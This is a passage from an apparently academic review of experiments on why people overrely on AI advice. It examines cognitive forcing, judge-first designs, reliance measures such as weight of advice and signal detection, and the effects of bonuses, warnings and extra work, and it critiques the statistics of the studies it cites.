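The effort explanation fits the required reply better. People had to write the reply whether or not they then followed the chatbot, so it didn't make deferring take more effort than refusing. However, this explanation doesn't account for the success of the warning, which people could dismiss with almost no effort. The warning may have made people think, or it may only have raised their estimate of the chance of an error (*q* in the rule) by signaling that something was wrong.

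The experiment also measured something broader than overreliance. A suggestion may be good even if the chatbot flatters someone before making it, so following it isn't necessarily a mistake. The hotel is the clearest case in which people could see that the advice was bad.

### Explanations with parts left out

If people only needed to think more, an incomplete explanation might work better than a complete one, because they would have to fill in the gaps. De Jong, Paananen and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in two studies in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*. In one, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network whose links had different weights. In the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar in short texts. In both studies, an AI suggested a solution with no explanation, a partial explanation or a full one.

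Partial explanations reduced overreliance compared with no explanation, but full ones reduced it more. The effort account explains both results, because a fuller explanation leaves less work to do, so more people check the answer. Since even a partial explanation makes checking easier, its advantage over no explanation is weak evidence for forcing.

The result probably would not apply to every kind of explanation. Bansal and colleagues' logic questions came with arguments that sounded equally good for right and wrong answers. A full argument of that kind gives people more reasons to believe a wrong answer, so leaving some of it out might do less harm.

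### Questions about an AI's plan

The kind of thinking a forcing step asks for may also matter. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) studied the plans that many AI systems now write before they start a long task. Their 214 participants reviewed plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews or reorganising the minutes of a council meeting. Three of the plans had a planted error, which carried over into the draft. One plan included an inappropriate step, one left out an essential step and one added irrelevant steps.

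Participants first rated how ready the AI's work was. One group then had to say what the AI had assumed in at least one step of the plan. Another had to pick the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group answered both sets of questions, and a control group just clicked "Proceed". Everyone then rated the work again and wrote feedback. If participants accepted faulty work when they wrote their feedback, the researchers counted it as overreliance.

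Overreliance was lowest with the questions about assumptions and highest with the what-if questions, and these were the only two groups that differed significantly from each other. The paper's abstract describes the assumption questions as the most effective way to reduce overreliance, but neither set of questions, nor the two together, differed significantly from clicking "Proceed". The comparison does support the idea that asking people to think about a plan can help more or less depending on what they think about.

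The regression results, as described in the same paper, contradict its raw figures. According to the text, assumption questions roughly halved the odds of accurate feedback compared with the control group (an odds ratio of 0.45), and people were more accurate on tasks with errors. In the raw figures, the assumption group was the most accurate, all four groups rank in the opposite order to the regression, and people were less accurate on tasks with errors. The most likely explanation is that the regression estimated the odds of a mistake and the text describes them as the odds of an accurate answer. If so, assumption questions roughly halved the odds of a mistake, and the evidence for them is stronger than the simple comparisons suggest. But the paper also reports no significant difference between the assumption and control groups in the adjusted comparisons, which is hard to reconcile with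 that explanation.

Even a clear benefit would not show that the questions worked by making people think. For each step of the plan, the assumption questions offered ready-made answers, which a language model had written to spell out what the step took for granted. These answers could have made the error easier to find by pointing people towards it. The what-if questions used a fixed template and gave no such help.

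### Errors that a careful look doesn't reveal

Forcing can also fail because nothing in the case shows that the AI is wrong. Vejandla, Ray and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific Reports*, tested three forcing designs with 373 people, who judged the risk of violence in psychiatric emergencies with recommendations from a biased AI. According to Poonsiriwong and colleagues, none of the designs reduced the effect of the AI's bias, and they failed particularly among people low in need for cognition.

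In an earlier experiment on similar decisions, *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (2022), participants read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline and decided whether to send medical help or the police. The experimenters randomly varied the race and religion of the man in crisis. A biased AI in such a task could recommend the police more often for Black men than for white men in the same situation.

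Someone who reads one of these summaries carefully may disagree with the recommendation, but one summary isn't enough to prove that the AI is biased. To see the bias, they would have to compare the AI's recommendations for many similar men, or ask what it would have recommended if this man had been white. People can notice rice in a photograph within thirty seconds, but spending thirty seconds on a call summary may only give them time to think of reasons why the AI could be right.

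### Does forcing help people who like to think?

Need for cognition may explain who benefits from forcing. Buçinca and colleagues asked workers four questions from the standard questionnaire for this trait and split the workers at the median score. They conclude that forcing helped the high scorers more and could therefore widen the gap between the groups. Later work has taken up this conclusion. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), for example, reports that people high in need for cognition benefit more from forcing, and gives this as one reason for studying the trait.

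The figures for the meals that the AI got wrong offer less support than the conclusion suggests:

| Result when the AI was wrong | High scorers, plain | High scorers, forcing | Low scorers, plain | Low scorers, forcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed the right ingredient | 8% | 29% | 9% | 26% |
| Removed the AI's wrong ingredient | 77% | 57% | 50% | 37% |
| Made the best decision overall | 2% | 11% | 3% | 6% |

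High scorers improved by 21 points at finding the right ingredient and low scorers by 17, and both gains were significant. The case that forcing helped one group more rests on the other two rows, where the change was significant for high scorers but not for low scorers. That pattern doesn't establish a significant difference between the groups, which would require a direct comparison of the two changes, and the researchers report no such test.

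The published standard errors allow a rough test of whether high and low scorers differed. Forcing reduced overreliance by 20 points among high scorers and 13 among low scorers, a difference of 7 points with a standard error of about 11. For the best overall decision, the gains differed by 6 points, with a standard error of about 4. Both differences could be due to chance. Forcing may well help people who like to think more than it helps others, and Vejandla and colleagues' results also suggest this, but the meal experiment doesn't establish it.

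The table also shows that, with the plain designs, high scorers followed the AI's wrong suggestion 77% of the time and low scorers only 50%, a gap more than three times its standard error. This is puzzling for the effort account, because if people overrely to avoid thinking, low scorers, who dislike thinking, should overrely more. The low scorers still did no better, because they made more mistakes of their own, removing some other wrong ingredient 38% of the time, compared with 16% for high scorers.

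One possible reason is that some low scorers answered carelessly, without working out the answer or paying much attention to the AI. Careless answers rarely match a particular wrong suggestion when there are ten options, so they make overreliance look lower. The researchers had already excluded 49 people who mostly chose ingredients that were not on the plate, but milder carelessness could remain. If so, a low rate of overreliance can reflect too little effort as well as careful checking.

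### How much people dislike forcing

Users may refuse to put up with cognitive forcing. Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. The average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, show only a mild trade-off.

| Rating | No AI | Plain designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task was difficult | 3.66 | 2.86 | 2.84 |
| The system was complex | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |
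| Would like to use the system often | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |
| Trust in the AI's suggestions | – | 3.91 | 3.72 |

People found the forcing designs significantly more complex than the plain ones, but not more difficult. They also liked and trusted them slightly less, though not significantly. It is odd that reported difficulty didn't rise, since the forcing step is supposed to make people think harder. The extra thought may have been too slight to notice, or people may have rated the difficulty of the meals rather than of the whole procedure.

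The stronger evidence for a trade-off comes from correlations. When the AI was wrong, people who trusted and liked the system more were less likely to find the right answer. But people who notice an AI's mistakes have good reason to trust it less afterwards, so these correlations could arise even if nobody minded the cognitive forcing.

Dislike of effort also doesn't explain who objected. Among people high in need for cognition, forcing lowered both trust (from 3.89 to 3.56) and the wish to use the system (from 3.75 to 3.44). Among low scorers, trust stayed at 3.93 and the wish to use the system rose slightly. The researchers again did not test the difference between the groups. If the difference is real, people who would have thought about the advice anyway may have found the extra step redundant. One of the 12 people Ghosh and colleagues interviewed called the assumption questions "more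 annoying than helpful".

Most of the other interviewees were more positive, and seven of them named the version with no questions as the least useful. In the main experiment, people rated the two sets of questions together as more helpful than either alone, although the combination did not significantly reduce overreliance. Similarly, O'Sullivan and Schofield interviewed 20 doctors and students about their cases, and those who had used the SLOW checklist liked it, even though it did not measurably improve accuracy in the trial. Whether users like or dislike a forcing step is therefore a poor guide to whether it works.

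Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing only on the small share of decisions where it is likely to help, which would also limit the annoyance. In their experiment, those would be the meals on which the AI had less than about a 79% chance of being right. Selecting such cases requires a reliable estimate of when the AI is likely to be wrong. If the AI in the meal task based its confidence only on the ingredients it had recognised, that estimate would often be too optimistic, because rice it had not recognised would not lower its confidence.

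## What people do with advice once they have their own answer

Answering before seeing the AI's advice was one of the forcing steps that reduced overreliance in the meal experiment. This step also lets researchers test the effort account. If people drop their own right answer for the AI's wrong one, they can't be doing it to avoid the work of forming an answer, because they have already done that work.

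### What a first answer rules out

In a judge-first design, a person who learns that the AI disagrees can keep their answer, switch to the AI's or look at the case again. The first two take a click at most, while looking again takes real work. People who want to save effort will therefore not look again, but saving effort gives them no reason to prefer the AI's answer to their own. If they switch, they must have another reason, such as respect for the machine or a wish to share responsibility.

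People can still save effort in this test. If they know that advice is coming, they may guess at first and plan to take the AI's answer. Experimenters can discourage this by paying for the first answer as well as the final one. Resolving a disagreement also takes effort, so someone may switch because a second look seems too much work and the AI seems more likely to be right. Switching for that reason can be sensible if the AI is usually right.

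### Measuring how far advice moves people

The procedure comes from research on human advisers, where Sniezek and Buckley (1995), in *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making*, introduced it as the judge-advisor system. When answers are numbers, researchers usually calculate the weight of advice:

(final answer − first answer)/(advice − first answer).

Suppose a lender puts the risk that a borrower will default at 20%, an AI puts it at 60%, and the lender settles on 30%. The weight of advice is (30 − 20)/(60 − 20) = 0.25. A weight of 0 means the lender kept the original estimate, and a weight of 1 means the lender adopted the AI's. The measure becomes unreliable when the two initial estimates are close. If the lender says 50%, the AI says 52%, and the lender then moves to 60%, the weight is 5. The measure also doesn't account for whether the advice was good.

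For answers that are right or wrong, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed a pair of measures. One is the share of right first answers that people keep when the advice is wrong. The other is the share of wrong first answers that people correct when the advice is right. Suppose someone answers 100 yes-or-no questions and is right on 70 at first, while the AI is right on 80:

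| First answer | AI's advice | Questions | What the person does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 56 | Keeps all 56 |
| Right | Wrong | 14 | Keeps 10, switches on 4 |
| Wrong | Right | 24 | Keeps 12, switches on 12 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 6 | Keeps all 6 |

When the advice is wrong, this person keeps 10 of their 14 right answers (71%), so their rate of harmful switching is 29%. They correct half of their wrong answers when the advice is right, and finish with 78 right answers.

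The usual measure of overreliance is the share of the AI's wrong suggestions that the person ends up agreeing with, which here is 10 of 20, or 50%. But on six of those 10 questions, the person had already chosen the same wrong answer, so the AI misled them only four times. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that nobody can infer reliance when the first answer and the advice agree. For the same reason, *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines reliance as the probability that someone chooses the AI's answer when it differs from their own, which here is 16 out of 38, or 42%.

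These measures require a person's first answer, but people rarely write one down before they ask a chatbot. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025), a field study of students' conversations with ChatGPT, calls for a measure of reliance that doesn't require one.

### Right answers abandoned for wrong advice

Schemmer and colleagues tried their measures on 199 online workers, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The workers classified each review, saw the AI's answer and could then change their own. Half of them also saw the words that had most influenced the AI. Workers earned 12 cents for each right answer. The AI was right on 86% of reviews in general, but the researchers picked 16 for the experiment so that it was right on only eight.

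When the AI was wrong, people gave up 28% of their right answers without highlighted words and 31% with them, not a significant difference. They had already read the review and answered, so the work of forming an answer can't explain why they gave it up.

But without highlights, people were right only 55.5% of the time before they saw any advice, and guessing would have made them right 50% of the time. If they either knew the answer or guessed, they knew about 11% of the answers, and four in five of their right answers were lucky guesses. So when they gave up a right answer because the AI disagreed, they were often giving up a guess, which is hardly deference.

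The rate was higher among doctors. Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, showed photographs of 21 eardrums to 259 Swedish primary care physicians and medical students. Participants had 30 seconds to classify each eardrum as normal, acutely infected or having fluid behind it. They then went through the same photographs in a new order, with diagnoses from a simulated AI that was wrong on three of them.

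Without the AI, participants had diagnosed those three photographs correctly 322 times. After seeing its advice, they changed 174 of those diagnoses (54%) to wrong ones. Some would have changed anyway, because people don't always give the same answer twice. Even when the AI agreed with a correct first diagnosis, participants changed it to a wrong one up to 9% of the time.

The totals give a fairer estimate, since random changes in each direction should roughly cancel out. Correct diagnoses of the three photographs fell from 322 to 192, so the wrong advice reduced them by about 130, or 40%. No group repeated the task without the AI, so this assumes that participants would otherwise have done about as well the second time.

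After wrong AI suggestions, the accuracy of the most experienced physicians, those with at least 11 years of practice, fell from 56% to 36% on the three photographs. This was a slightly larger drop than the medical students', from 35% to 17%. Hedman and colleagues still conclude that the suggestions did not mislead the experienced group, because those physicians abandoned 0.9 right diagnoses for each one they kept, compared with 1.4 among the students. They treat any ratio below 1 as a sign that the AI was not misleading people, but a ratio of 0.9 means that the physicians gave up about 47% of their right diagnoses.

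The eardrum study is a weaker test of the effort account than the hotel review study. The photographs came back in a new order, so participants had to remember each diagnosis or work it out again, and taking the AI's suggestion could save them that work. They also had some reason to defer to the AI, because they had been less confident about these three photographs from the start. Across the whole set, when a participant and the AI disagreed and one of them was right, the AI was right 83% of the time, but participants did not know this because nobody had told them how accurate it was.

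Both studies therefore found harmful switching where people had only weak grounds for their first answers. Testing the authority account requires people with strong grounds. For example, participants could prove their answer to a maze by tracing the way out, and researchers could then measure how many switch when an AI suggests a different exit.

### Good advice turned down

Recording a first answer can also make people too attached to it. When the AI was right and their first answer was wrong, Schemmer's participants kept their answer 70% of the time without highlights and 61% of the time with them.

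When Hedman's participants first answered wrong and then received correct advice, they were still wrong in 746 of 1,530 cases, or 49%. That share may be too high, because the counts behind it imply that participants were right 78% of the time when the advice was correct, but the paper gives 83% elsewhere. If 83% is correct, the share could be as low as a third.

People are just as stubborn with human advisers. In *Receiving other people's advice*, Yaniv (2004) found that people gave more weight to their own opinion than to an adviser's, and that those who knew more about the subject discounted the advice more. People also gave advice less weight the further it was from their own view. Discounting distant advice protects people from an adviser's wild errors, but it also means that they resist correct advice most when their own view is furthest from the truth.

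People may use advice better if they don't form their own opinion first. In *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*, Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012) had people estimate the calories in foods with the help of other people's estimates. Participants who could not form their own estimate first made better use of the advice and were more accurate than those who could. This is a reason not to ask people for their own answer first in every setting. However, these participants could combine several people's estimates and check them against each other, which isn't possible with a single AI's answer.

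The most extreme case of people clinging to their own answers comes from professionals. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, gave 19 veterinary radiologists X-rays of 40 dogs and asked which of 33 possible findings each one showed. An AI flagged the findings it classified as present. Eleven radiologists saw the flags from the start, and eight saw them only after recording a provisional diagnosis.

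Those eight radiologists went on to change 70 of their 10,560 answers. Even when they disagreed with the AI, they changed their answer only about 5% of the time. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that reopening a finished case takes effort of its own, because the radiologist has to stop, reassess and reaffirm a decision. The radiologists often spent little time on the AI's output, which is consistent with that explanation. In a judge-first design, then, saving effort can lead to underreliance, because leaving the first answer alone is easiest.

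It is harder to tell how much good advice the judge-first radiologists turned down. The AI was right on 94% of findings and they were right on 90%, but only 7% of the findings were present, so someone who reported nothing would have been right on 93%. Nearly half of the AI's flags were wrong, judged by the majority view of an earlier panel of radiologists, so ignoring a flag was often correct.

### Judging before or after the advice

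The radiologists who saw the AI's flags from the start agreed with it slightly more than those who judged first, on 91% of findings compared with 89%. They also reported more of the findings the AI flagged, 71% compared with 65%.

This is what anchoring would produce, and it can be tested more closely because a flag appeared only when the AI's confidence reached 60%. Findings at 59% and 61% look much alike, so a sudden jump in reporting at 60% would suggest that the flag itself had swayed radiologists. The estimated jump was 24 percentage points for those who saw the flags from the start and 11 for the judge-first group. But the judge-first group hardly changed anything after seeing the flags, so most of its jump probably had another cause. The 13-point difference between the groups is a better estimate of the anchoring effect.

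The anchoring occurred mostly with findings that did not need urgent care. Radiologists who saw the flags from the start reported 76% of these flagged findings, compared with 65% in the judge-first group. For critical findings, the figures were 67% and 65%. The effort account predicts this pattern, because a mistake about a critical finding has worse consequences and so justifies a more careful look. But Fogliato and colleagues made this comparison only after seeing the main results.

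Judging first did little to reduce agreement with the AI's errors. On the findings where the right answer was clearest, radiologists who saw the flags from the start agreed with the AI 38% of the time when it was wrong, compared with 34% in the judge-first group, a difference that could be due to chance. Radiologists in the judge-first group almost never changed an answer, so they must have reached nearly all of these wrong answers on their own. Without that group for comparison, the 38% would look like serious overreliance.

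Both groups averaged roughly 190 seconds per X-ray. Radiologists in the judge-first group said the AI had helped them with 17% of the images, compared with 36% in the other group, but with so few people this difference was not significant either.

A larger experiment found a clearer benefit from judging first. Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, had online workers predict either whether criminal defendants would break the terms of their release before trial (1,156 people) or whether borrowers would default on loans (732 people). Each person gave 40 predictions as probabilities, in steps of 10%, and earned a bonus for accuracy. The score for a prediction was

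1 − (prediction − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect prediction scores 1, and a prediction of 50% always scores 0.75.

| Who made the prediction | Defendants | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| People without the algorithm | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| People who saw the algorithm's prediction at once | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| Judge-first group, before seeing it | 0.772 | 0.799 |
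| Judge-first group, after seeing it | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| Algorithm alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

The judge-first group, who made their own predictions before seeing the algorithm's, did significantly better than people who saw the algorithm's prediction at once. Even their first predictions were almost as good as the final predictions of people who had the algorithm's help from the start. Green and Chen think the group had learned from the algorithm's earlier predictions. Better first predictions accounted for about 70% of the group's total advantage over people without the algorithm in the defendant task and 75% in the loan task.

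That is good for accuracy, but it makes the results harder for researchers to interpret. After a few rounds, the AI has already influenced a person's first answer, so that answer no longer shows what the person would have said without the AI.

In the judge-first group, Green and Chen found no significant relationship between how much weight people gave each of the algorithm's predictions and how accurate that prediction turned out to be. No group scored higher than the algorithm alone.

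### Equal accuracy, different mistakes

Two people can be right equally often and make opposite mistakes. Signal detection theory deals with this by measuring two things separately. Sensitivity is how well someone can tell cases where something is present from cases where it is absent. The criterion is how much evidence they need before they say that it is present. If *H* is the share of present cases that someone reports (hits) and *F* is the share of absent cases that they wrongly report (false alarms), then

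*d*′ = *Z*(*H*) − *Z*(*F*) and *c* = −½[*Z*(*H*) + *Z*(*F*)].

Here *d*′ is the sensitivity and *c* the criterion. *Z* converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a normal distribution, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Suppose two analysts look for matches in a set of files, half of which contain one:

| Analyst | Hits | False alarms | Sensitivity | Criterion | Accuracy |
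|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 84% | 50% | 1 | −0.5 | 67% |
| Strict | 50% | 16% | 1 | 0.5 | 67% |

The analysts are equally accurate and equally good at telling the files apart. But if a match leads to an arrest, the lenient analyst will accuse far more innocent people.

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, used this method to compare ways of presenting an AI's help. Their 290 participants looked at sets of 16 words, some of them misleading, and decided whether a particular theme was present. One group had no AI. Three groups got a recommendation that was right 70% of the time. One of these got the recommendation alone, one got it with an explanation, and one got it with tools for exploring other interpretations. The last group could explore the evidence and its uncertainties but got no recommendation, a design that Benk and Miller call hypothesis-driven.

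Neither accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between the groups, but people who got a recommendation needed less evidence before they said that a theme was present (a lower criterion). Compared with people who had no AI, the criterion was 0.19 lower for people who got only a recommendation, 0.34 lower for those who also got an explanation and 0.21 lower for those who got the exploration tools as well. The hypothesis-driven group's criterion did not differ significantly from that of people working alone. Its members took an average of 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 seconds for people who got only a recommendation.

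Knowing more about the task made people more sensitive but did not change their criterion. Benk and Miller infer that experts are as susceptible to this shift as novices, although all their participants were members of the public.

They call the shift a hidden bias, but it wasn't necessarily harmful. The baseline criterion in their model was 1.16, so people working alone were very reluctant to say a theme was present. For someone with a sensitivity of 1, lowering the criterion by 0.34 would raise false alarms from about 5% to 9% and hits from about 25% to 37%. If half of the puzzles contained the theme, that person would become more accurate. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how much worse a false alarm is than a miss.

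The shift isn't direct evidence of deference either. If the AI tended to mark themes as present, anyone who followed it some of the time would seem to need less evidence to do the same. Benk and Miller did not record participants' first answers, so they can't tell who changed their mind.

The same method can separate good judgement about advice from a general readiness to take it, if we count a switch to right advice as a hit and a switch to wrong advice as a false alarm. Without highlights, people switched 30% of the time when the AI was right and 28% when it was wrong, which gives a sensitivity of only about 0.04. They kept 72% of their right answers because they rarely switched at all, though Schemmer and colleagues took that figure as evidence that people could recognise wrong advice. With highlights, people switched to right advice 39% of the time and to wrong advice 31% of the time.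 The sensitivity was then about 0.23, so the highlights may have helped people a little to tell good advice from bad.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a study of AI advice based on more than one type of data, also found that participants were poor at telling good suggestions from bad, following 72% of the right ones and 61% of the wrong ones. Richer displays led them to follow the AI more often but didn't help them tell when it was wrong. Their accuracy still rose, from 62% with the simplest display to 67% with the richest, because the AI was right 75% of the time. Someone who followed every suggestion would have been more accurate than the average participant in any group.

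## Rewards, warnings and extra work for disagreeing

Researchers can also change how much a check is worth without changing the task or the advice. Under the rule for when to check, a check is worthwhile when *q* · *d* · (*L* − *k*) > *c*. A bonus for accuracy raises the loss from an error (*L*), a warning raises the believed chance of an error (*q*), and extra work after every disagreement raises the effort of correcting one (*k*). The effort account predicts that bonuses and warnings will reduce overreliance and that extra work will increase it.

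### Having to enter the right figure

In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues tested all three changes in one experiment with 2,784 online workers. Each worker saw ten tables from company reports on greenhouse gas emissions. Each table came with a number that an AI had supposedly extracted from it, and the worker had to say whether the number was correct. The researchers had chosen the numbers themselves and planted errors like those language models make in this task.

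They varied three things independently, which gave 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 groups:

- Half of the workers had to type in the right figure whenever they flagged one as wrong. The others only had to flag it.
- For half of the workers the first three figures were all right, and for the others they were all wrong.
- Half of the workers learned that the most accurate 10% would earn a bonus of £0.75, on top of £1.95 for the task.

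The results come from the last seven tables, four of which had a wrong figure. Workers who had to enter the right figure flagged significantly fewer figures and accepted significantly more wrong ones. They were still slightly more accurate overall (68% compared with 66%) because they also rejected fewer right ones. Over the 700 tables checked by every 100 workers, the requirement prevented about 14 more false alarms than it caused missed errors. When the researchers adjusted for the workers' characteristics, the gain in accuracy disappeared but the fall in flags remained.

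This result supports the effort account because the requirement added work only for people who disagreed with the AI. It didn't make the AI more credible or its errors harder to see, so the authority account doesn't explain why people accepted more of them. In signal detection terms, workers seem to have wanted more evidence before they disagreed.

It is less clear what the workers stopped doing. Some may have checked less carefully, while others may have noticed an error and left it because fixing it was too much trouble. A worker who knew a figure was wrong but couldn't find the right one also had a reason to accept it. Looking for the right figure may have shown some workers that the AI was right, which would explain part of the fall in false alarms.

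### A small bonus, three early mistakes and attitudes to AI

The bonus made no meaningful difference to accuracy or to the share of errors that workers accepted. It was a weak incentive. Only the top 10% of workers won it, so it was worth an average of 7.5 pence per worker, or 0.75 pence per table, and workers spent about 48 seconds on each of the later tables. A worker far from the top 10% gained nothing by catching one more error.

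Beck and colleagues suggest that workers may already have been doing their best. Workers caught 82% of errors such as a changed digit and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that took an understanding of the reporting rules to spot. Extra effort might not have helped with the rules, but workers also missed about a fifth of the simpler errors, so the bonus could have led them to catch more of those.

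Showing workers three wrong figures first didn't change how they judged the later ones either. This result doesn't fit the effort account well, because three errors in a row should raise anyone's estimate of *q*. But the paper describes no feedback, so workers could learn from the early errors only if they spotted them.

Attitudes to AI mattered more than the bonus or the early errors. A week before the task, 1,230 of the workers had answered six questions about AI and automation. Those with more favourable views accepted more wrong figures and were less accurate, and these attitudes predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. The effort and authority accounts can explain this equally well. People who like AI may expect fewer errors and so check less, or they may notice a discrepancy and accept the AI's figure anyway.

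The sceptics' advantage may also depend on the AI's error rate. They rejected more of both the correct and the incorrect figures, and this general readiness to disagree improved their accuracy because the AI was wrong on four of the last seven tables. If the AI were wrong one time in twenty, the same readiness could make people less accurate.

### Warning people that the AI makes mistakes

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, used a task in which participants could check a simulated AI's answers almost at a glance. Participants diagnosed a fictional disease from pictures of tissue by judging whether dark or light cells were more common. The AI labelled 60 samples and was wrong on ten of them. All ten had the same mix of cells, 60% of one colour and 40% of the other. Participants then classified another 25 samples without the AI.

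The table gives the error rates for the mix that the AI got wrong.

| Experiment | What participants read | Errors while the AI was on | Errors after it was switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 students) | Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| 1 | The AI is right 80% of the time | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | The AI is wrong 20% of the time | 13% | 7% |
| 2 (198 people) | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 2 | A general warning about errors and bias | 17% | 14% |
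| 3 (243 people) | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | The same general warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | The same warning, but no AI at any point | 4% | 6% |

Vicente and Matute conclude from the first experiment that stressing an AI's errors is better than stressing its accuracy, but the two groups who read how accurate the AI was did not differ significantly from each other. Only the group who read that the AI was wrong 20% of the time did significantly better than students who read nothing, and only in the second half of the trials with the AI. The general warning worked in the second experiment but made almost no difference in the third during the trials with the AI, although the two procedures were nearly the same.

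It is also unclear whether the warnings worked by raising *q*. After the first experiment, students who had read that the AI was right 80% of the time guessed that it had been wrong on 35% of samples. Those who had read that it was wrong 20% of the time guessed 27%, and those who had read nothing guessed 22%. The true figure was 17%. If only estimates of *q* mattered, the first group should have made the fewest errors, but it did not. However, the students made these guesses after the task and may have believed something else during it.

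The third experiment is more informative about deference than about warnings. People without the AI misjudged only 4% of the critical samples, so almost everyone could do the task, but people with the AI got about a third of them wrong. The effort account could still explain these errors, because participants earned a flat £1.30 and may not have bothered to look closely at 60 similar pictures.

That reply doesn't explain what happened after the AI was switched off. People who had copied its labels without looking at the samples would have had no way to learn which mix it got wrong. But the unwarned group misclassified 24% of the samples of that mix, compared with 6% for people who had never used the AI, and made few errors on most other mixes. Some of them had probably looked at the samples and let the AI's labels override the written rule, as the authority account predicts. The comparison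 is imperfect because the group without the AI had read the warning. Among people who had read the warning, those who had used the AI did not make significantly more errors than those who hadn't.

### Thirty seconds for each puzzle

Shaw and Nave ran three preregistered experiments on cognitive surrender, with 1,372 people in total. In the first, people who consulted a chatbot about puzzles usually followed its answers even when they were wrong. Access to the chatbot raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, although about half of its answers were wrong.

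The second experiment gave some of its 485 participants only 30 seconds for each puzzle. On a puzzle without the chatbot, the limit cut accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%, but it did not make people rely on the chatbot more. People with the limit opened the chatbot on 49.9% of puzzles, compared with 53.9% for those without a limit. Those who opened it followed its wrong answers 72.3% of the time with the limit and 74.6% without.

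Time pressure seems to have made it harder for people to correct the chatbot without making them more willing to follow it. In the pooled data from all the experiments, people under time pressure rejected a wrong answer and then found the right one in only 6.2% of cases, about 12 points lower than usual. They rejected it and still got the puzzle wrong in 13.8% of cases, about 8 points higher than usual. A simple effort account might predict more reliance when time is short, but asking a chatbot and reading its reply also takes time, and some people who opened it may have run out of time before answering.

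Shaw and Nave recorded when people opened the chatbot but not whether they worked through its answers. In August 2026, Cao registered a trial, *Cognitive Load and Reliance on AI Recommendations* (2026), to study mental load by giving about 600 people in China and the United States easy and difficult problems with right and wrong AI advice. It has no published results. The registered outcomes are accuracy and confidence, so this trial may also not show how much people check the AI's advice.

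### Pay combined with feedback

In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, with 450 people, one group earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned after each puzzle whether their answer was right. The other group had neither the rewards nor the feedback.

| Result | No reward or feedback | Reward and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected the chatbot's wrong answer after consulting it | 20.0% | 42.3% |
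| Followed its right answer after consulting it | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Solved the puzzle when the chatbot was set to be wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Solved the puzzle with no chatbot available | 42.4% | 64.2% |

People with the reward and feedback rejected more of the chatbot's wrong answers and fewer of its right ones, but they still followed 57.7% of the wrong ones. Shaw and Nave argue that feedback should have corrected a simple overestimate of the chatbot's accuracy, so the remaining overreliance must have a deeper cause.

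The last two rows of the table suggest a more ordinary explanation for part of it. Even with the reward and feedback, people working alone got 36% of the puzzles wrong, so some would have given the chatbot's tempting answer anyway. Compared with having no chatbot, a faulty chatbot lowered accuracy by 12 points without the reward and feedback and by 19 points with them. The increase could be due to chance, because each person did only one puzzle without the chatbot. But the harm did not shrink, so the reward and feedback may have made people better at the puzzles without making them less vulnerable to bad advice.

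The experiment can't separate the effects of the monetary reward and the feedback. The reward raised *L*, while the feedback could teach people that the chatbot was often wrong, which would raise *q*.

### Rewards when errors are hard to find

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked people about small film details that were hard to check from memory, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. Participants could decline to answer, and the AI they used was almost always wrong. In three of the five experiments, with 2,508 people, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one.

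People asked the AI for advice slightly less often when money was at stake. In one experiment, average requests fell from 5.27 to 4.53 out of a possible six. Across the three experiments, accuracy with the AI rose from 7–11% to 14–17%, still well below the 27–33% accuracy of people who had the same money at stake but no AI.

The AI's advice cost people money. An answer was worth giving only if it was more likely to be right than wrong. In the experiment that reminded people of the payments before every question, people with the AI answered 16% of questions correctly, declined 8% and lost an average of 6 cents per question. People without it answered 27% correctly, declined 41% and lost about half a cent per question. Those with the AI presumably thought its answers were probably right. If so, *q* seemed low to them, and a larger *L* gave them little extra reason to check.

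In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a bonus helped people without AI assistance but didn't reduce overreliance among those who had it. On the items that the AI got wrong, the bonus raised the accuracy of unassisted raters from 61.4% to 67.1%. These raters could evidently find a few more errors by trying harder, although the improvement was only just significant (*p* = 0.049).

### More at stake and more wrong advice accepted

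*Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2025) found that overreliance rose when more was at stake, contrary to the effort account's prediction. Fifty-two people looked for a made-up bone disease in X-rays of computer-generated creatures, first alone and then with an AI that was right on 28 of the 40 images. One group could earn a £1.50 bonus, while the other could earn £4.50 and was told that the disease was life-threatening. The second group spent longer on each diagnosis with the AI but accepted more of the AI's wrong answers, a small to medium effect (*r* = 0.27).

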